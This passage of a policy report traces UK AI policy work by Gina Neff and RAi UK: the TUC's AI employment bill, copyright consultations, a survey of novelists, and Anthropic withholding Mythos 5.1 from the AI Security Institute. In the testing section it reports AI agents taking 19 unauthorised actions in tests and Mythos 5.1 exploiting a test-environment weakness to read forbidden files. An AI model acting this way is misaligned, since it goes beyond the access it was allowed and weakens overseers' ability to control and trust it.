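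Most of Public Voices in AI would not pass Davies's test. The participants in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton discussed AI and the public good in general, and no organisation had promised to act on their conclusions. In fairness, the project was research, meant to produce evidence and methods for others to use, so the case for it depends on whether anyone with power over AI uses them.

### Whether any decision changed

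Oman and Cannizzaro's slides, *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, list the project's intended outcomes, which include more public evidence in policy documents and industry codes of practice. The slides also mention possible further work with the Cabinet Office and the Welsh Government. But the accounts by the project team, the panel and the two community groups do not name any developer, funder or government department that changed a decision about AI because of the work. The project may still have had some influence that was not recorded, since officials do not always say where their ideas came from.

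The panel had its best opportunity to influence decisions when it met DSIT officials, whose designs were still at an early stage and so easier to change. Connected by Data does not report what the officials did with the panel's advice.

The clearest change was in Edinburgh and concerned e-bikes, not AI. In March 2025 the city council considered a motion to restrict or regulate them, which complained of "reckless weaving" by riders. The Observatory sent a deputation to explain that low pay forces riders to hurry, and councillors passed an amended version. Villares calls this "a small but significant win". The Observatory has since won money from another funder, the Regenerative Futures Fund, according to the University of Edinburgh. It has also gathered four months of survey data on riders' safety, which the Scottish press reported in March 2026 (Main, 2026, *Media spotlight rider safety research*).

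## Policy work: employment law, copyright and the testing of AI models

Neff's role is easier to trace in policy work than in RAi UK's grants or Public Voices in AI. Between 2023 and 2026 she co-chaired the taskforce that produced a draft employment law, co-wrote responses to two government consultations and contributed to an article about who gets to test the most powerful AI models. She did some of this work for the centre and some for RAi UK.

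### The AI Fringe, autumn 2023

In November 2023 the UK government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers worried that these models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or might escape human control. The guest list was short. The AI Fringe, a week of talks and debates held in London alongside the summit, covered subjects and included people that the summit had left out.

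RAi UK was a founding partner of the Fringe. Members of its team spoke there about responsible AI research, national security, the future of work, and what AI could mean for marginalised communities, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. In a statement the centre published on 30 November, after the Fringe had ended, Neff said that AI safety "isn't just a technical problem" or only a challenge for the future. She said employers and workers were already struggling with AI and needed help from researchers, policymakers and civil society.

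Neff argued that a model can pass every laboratory test and still do harm, for instance if an employer uses it to rank staff by a bad measure. She did not deny that safety also has a technical side. Supporters of the summit's narrower agenda could reply that Britain already had regulators for discrimination and data protection, but no one responsible for checking new models for dangerous abilities.

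The two agendas overlapped in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit. It called for AI that was "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" as well as safe, and RAi UK cited it in support of its own work. But the summit's main practical result in Britain was a technical body, the AI Safety Institute, which the government launched that month to test advanced models and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Three years after the launch, Neff wrote about the institute's difficulties.

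### The Trades Union Congress's AI bill, 2024

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation that most British unions belong to, was already working on the problems Neff described. In September 2023 it set up a taskforce on AI at work, co-chaired by Neff and Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary. On 18 April 2024 the TUC published the taskforce's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, a model law written for a government to adopt. The bill had no formal standing in Parliament.

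Lawyers at the AI Law Consultancy, part of the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, drafted the text. An advisory committee included unions, research institutes, MPs from several parties, the technology industry body techUK and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers. Neff took part as director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, not on behalf of RAi UK. The centre issued its own press release, headed "Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI".

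The bill dealt mainly with "high-risk" decisions, those with legal or similarly serious effects on a worker or job applicant, such as hiring and dismissal. Its main provisions were:

- Employers would have to assess the risks of an AI system before using it for these decisions, consult workers about it and keep a register of the systems they used.
- Workers and applicants could ask for a personal explanation of a decision that went against them, and have a human being reconsider it.
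- A dismissal that relied unfairly on AI would count automatically as unfair dismissal.
- Workers would find it easier to bring discrimination claims over AI, but an employer that had properly audited a system it bought could use that as a defence.
- Employers could not use emotion recognition technology to a worker's disadvantage.
- Employees would gain a right to disconnect outside working hours, and unions a right to data about their members.

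Employers had reasons to object to the bill. Its definition of high risk is broad, and many firms use software to sort applications or allocate shifts. A small company that buys such a product cannot see how it works, yet would have to assess it and explain its decisions. Employers could also point out that the Equality Act and data protection law already apply to AI. The Conservative government of the time similarly preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, fearing that early legislation would hold back innovation.

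But people rarely use existing legal rights if they don't know they need them. An applicant rejected by software usually doesn't know why, or even that software was involved. The register and the right to an explanation were meant to deal with this.

The complaint about small firms is harder to answer, and it later found some support in Parliament. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The TUC's bill put most of its duties on employers, who are often not in the best position to do so.

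The bill had not become law by late 2026. Labour, which won the July 2024 election, had promised to make employers consult staff before introducing surveillance technology. Its main employment law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, did not include this requirement or the TUC's proposals on AI.

Another 2025 law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, moved partly in the opposite direction by allowing organisations to automate significant decisions in more circumstances. People can still challenge such a decision and ask for a human to intervene, which resembles one of the TUC's proposals. But this protection applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If a manager considers an AI system's recommendation and then follows it, the Act's protection doesn't apply, although the TUC's bill would cover the decision.

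The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Its report called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. A few weeks later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

### Two government consultations

Neff's next recorded policy work was for RAi UK. She co-wrote its responses to two consultations that the government opened in late 2024, so it is impossible to tell which arguments were hers.

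#### The AI Management Essentials tool

In November 2024 DSIT published a draft of AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire aimed mainly at small and medium-sized companies. It asks, for example, whether an organisation keeps a record of its AI systems, assesses their risks and tells people how it uses them. DSIT based the questions on existing standards and rules, including the European Union's AI Act, so that a small firm would not have to work through hundreds of pages of them.

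The tool includes some of the same measures as the TUC's bill, such as records and risk assessments, but makes them voluntary. It could help a firm that wants to manage AI well, and it costs much less than an outside audit, but a careless firm can ignore it or rate itself too highly. DSIT considered building the tool into government purchasing, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to complete it, but also to overstate how well they manage AI.

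#### Copyright and AI

The other consultation was far more controversial. AI companies train language models on large amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the government proposed to let the companies copy this material for training unless the owner had opted out. In return, they would have to be more open about what they used. Ministers hoped this would attract AI development to Britain and give copyright owners more control than they had in practice.

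Writers, musicians and publishers objected that the proposal put the burden on them instead of on AI developers. An author would have to find a way to opt out every copy of a book online, including pirated ones, and could not remove the book from a model that a company had already trained. AI developers replied that they could not negotiate with millions of owners one by one, and that they could train their models in another country if British law was too strict.

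In November 2025, nine months after the consultation closed, the centre published its own research on the subject, *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*. Clementine Collett, a researcher at the centre, surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 people who work in the fiction industry, such as agents and editors. Just over half (51%) of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income, often because they had lost the other writing jobs that support a novelist. Most of the novelists (85%) expected their income to fall in the future.

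Most of those surveyed opposed the government's opt-out and wanted companies to ask permission first and pay. However, a third of the novelists used AI themselves, mainly for tasks such as looking up information.

These figures are good evidence that novelists are worried, but weaker evidence of what will happen to them. Writers who fear AI may have been more willing to answer, and a novelist cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other pressures on income. The finding about lost work is more useful because respondents were reporting something they had experienced rather than making a forecast.

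Collett wrote the report at the centre, while the consultation response is RAi UK's. Neff directs the centre and co-wrote the response for RAi UK, but neither document should be taken as the view of both organisations.

Ministers retreated from the opt-out, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. RAi UK and the centre, like thousands of others, had wanted the government to consult the people affected, but the campaign by well-known musicians and writers probably had more to do with the change than any academic submission.

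By October the law had not changed, and Narayan told an audience at the Labour Party conference that copyright made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position". Breese explains that a developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material. A developer that uses other people's work without permission risks being sued, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

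British copyright law also gives novelists only limited protection. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, partly for copying its pictures during training. Getty dropped that part of the claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Keeping the law as it is may therefore protect authors from developers in Britain but do little about models trained abroad, including the leading American and Chinese ones.

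### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, September 2026

Much of the AI Security Institute's influence depends on testing models before release, while developers can still fix problems. In April 2026 it tested an early version of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusually strong hacking abilities. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

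In July the institute ran 122 tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some reached real systems outside the test, though the institute found no resulting harm.

#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not let the institute test it beforehand, although it had given comparable American organisations access. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

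Neither Anthropic nor the British government publicly gave a reason for the decision. Anthropic did not reply to a request for comment from the technology news site ITPro, and the government neither disputed the report nor criticised the company. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The spokesperson added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, ahead of its release. The reported refusal therefore concerned one model at one stage, and the wider relationship continued.

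Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's account of its own tests, helps to explain why that stage mattered. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on the same day, except that Fable has stronger safeguards, which block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The institute could use Fable 5.1 after the launch like anyone else, but the safeguards would make it harder to measure the dangerous abilities it most wanted to test.

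Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself but also used external testers, including METR, an American research organisation. One external partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. The problems found by outside testers are an argument for using more of them. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

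The US government may have influenced the decision. In June it had temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When it lifted the controls, Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad. That statement is about Mythos 5, so it makes US pressure over Mythos 5.1 plausible but doesn't prove it.

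#### RAi UK's article and the argument over access

On 11 September RAi UK published an article on the refusal. Aled Lloyd Owen was the lead author, with contributions from Neff, Gopal Ramchurn and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton. Its main claim, which appears in the title, is that the refusal "heralds the end of the road for mutual collaboration" on assessing frontier AI. The article brought RAi UK even closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers.

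UK officials feared that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. In reactions collected by The Next Web, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought that the US increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious".

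For a few weeks it looked too hopeful to treat the one withheld model as an exception, even though OpenAI had just submitted its own. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to a Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

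The position reversed on 12 October, when Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access, after working closely with the US government. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

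RAi UK's prediction was therefore wrong in the short term, since collaboration resumed within about a month. Its concern about the arrangement was better founded. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective, but point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on goodwill. The October agreement did not change that, and it also showed that the companies' goodwill may not be enough, because the American government can intervene.

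Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights over AI, argued for making independent tests compulsory. Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, eWeek reports. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might then delay its British launch or leave the market. If the US government forbade the company to share the model, the company would also face contradictory orders, and it would probably obey the government of its larger market.

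### Evidence to Parliament by others at RAi UK

Others at RAi UK besides Neff also do policy work. Sarah Kiden, for example, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for the inquiry that produced its September 2026 report. The committee examined AI at work. It also examined facial recognition in public places and the profiling of prisoners, two subjects that overlap with the work of RAi UK's PROBabLE Futures project.

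Any one witness's influence is difficult to judge. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence, and its summary does not name the witnesses behind its conclusions. Even if a recommendation closely matched a submission, that would not show who had persuaded the committee, because many witnesses probably made similar points.

The committee observed that the government had focused on the benefits of AI for growth. It wanted ministers to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk, and said this need not prevent growth where AI could be used safely. The government had two months to reply.
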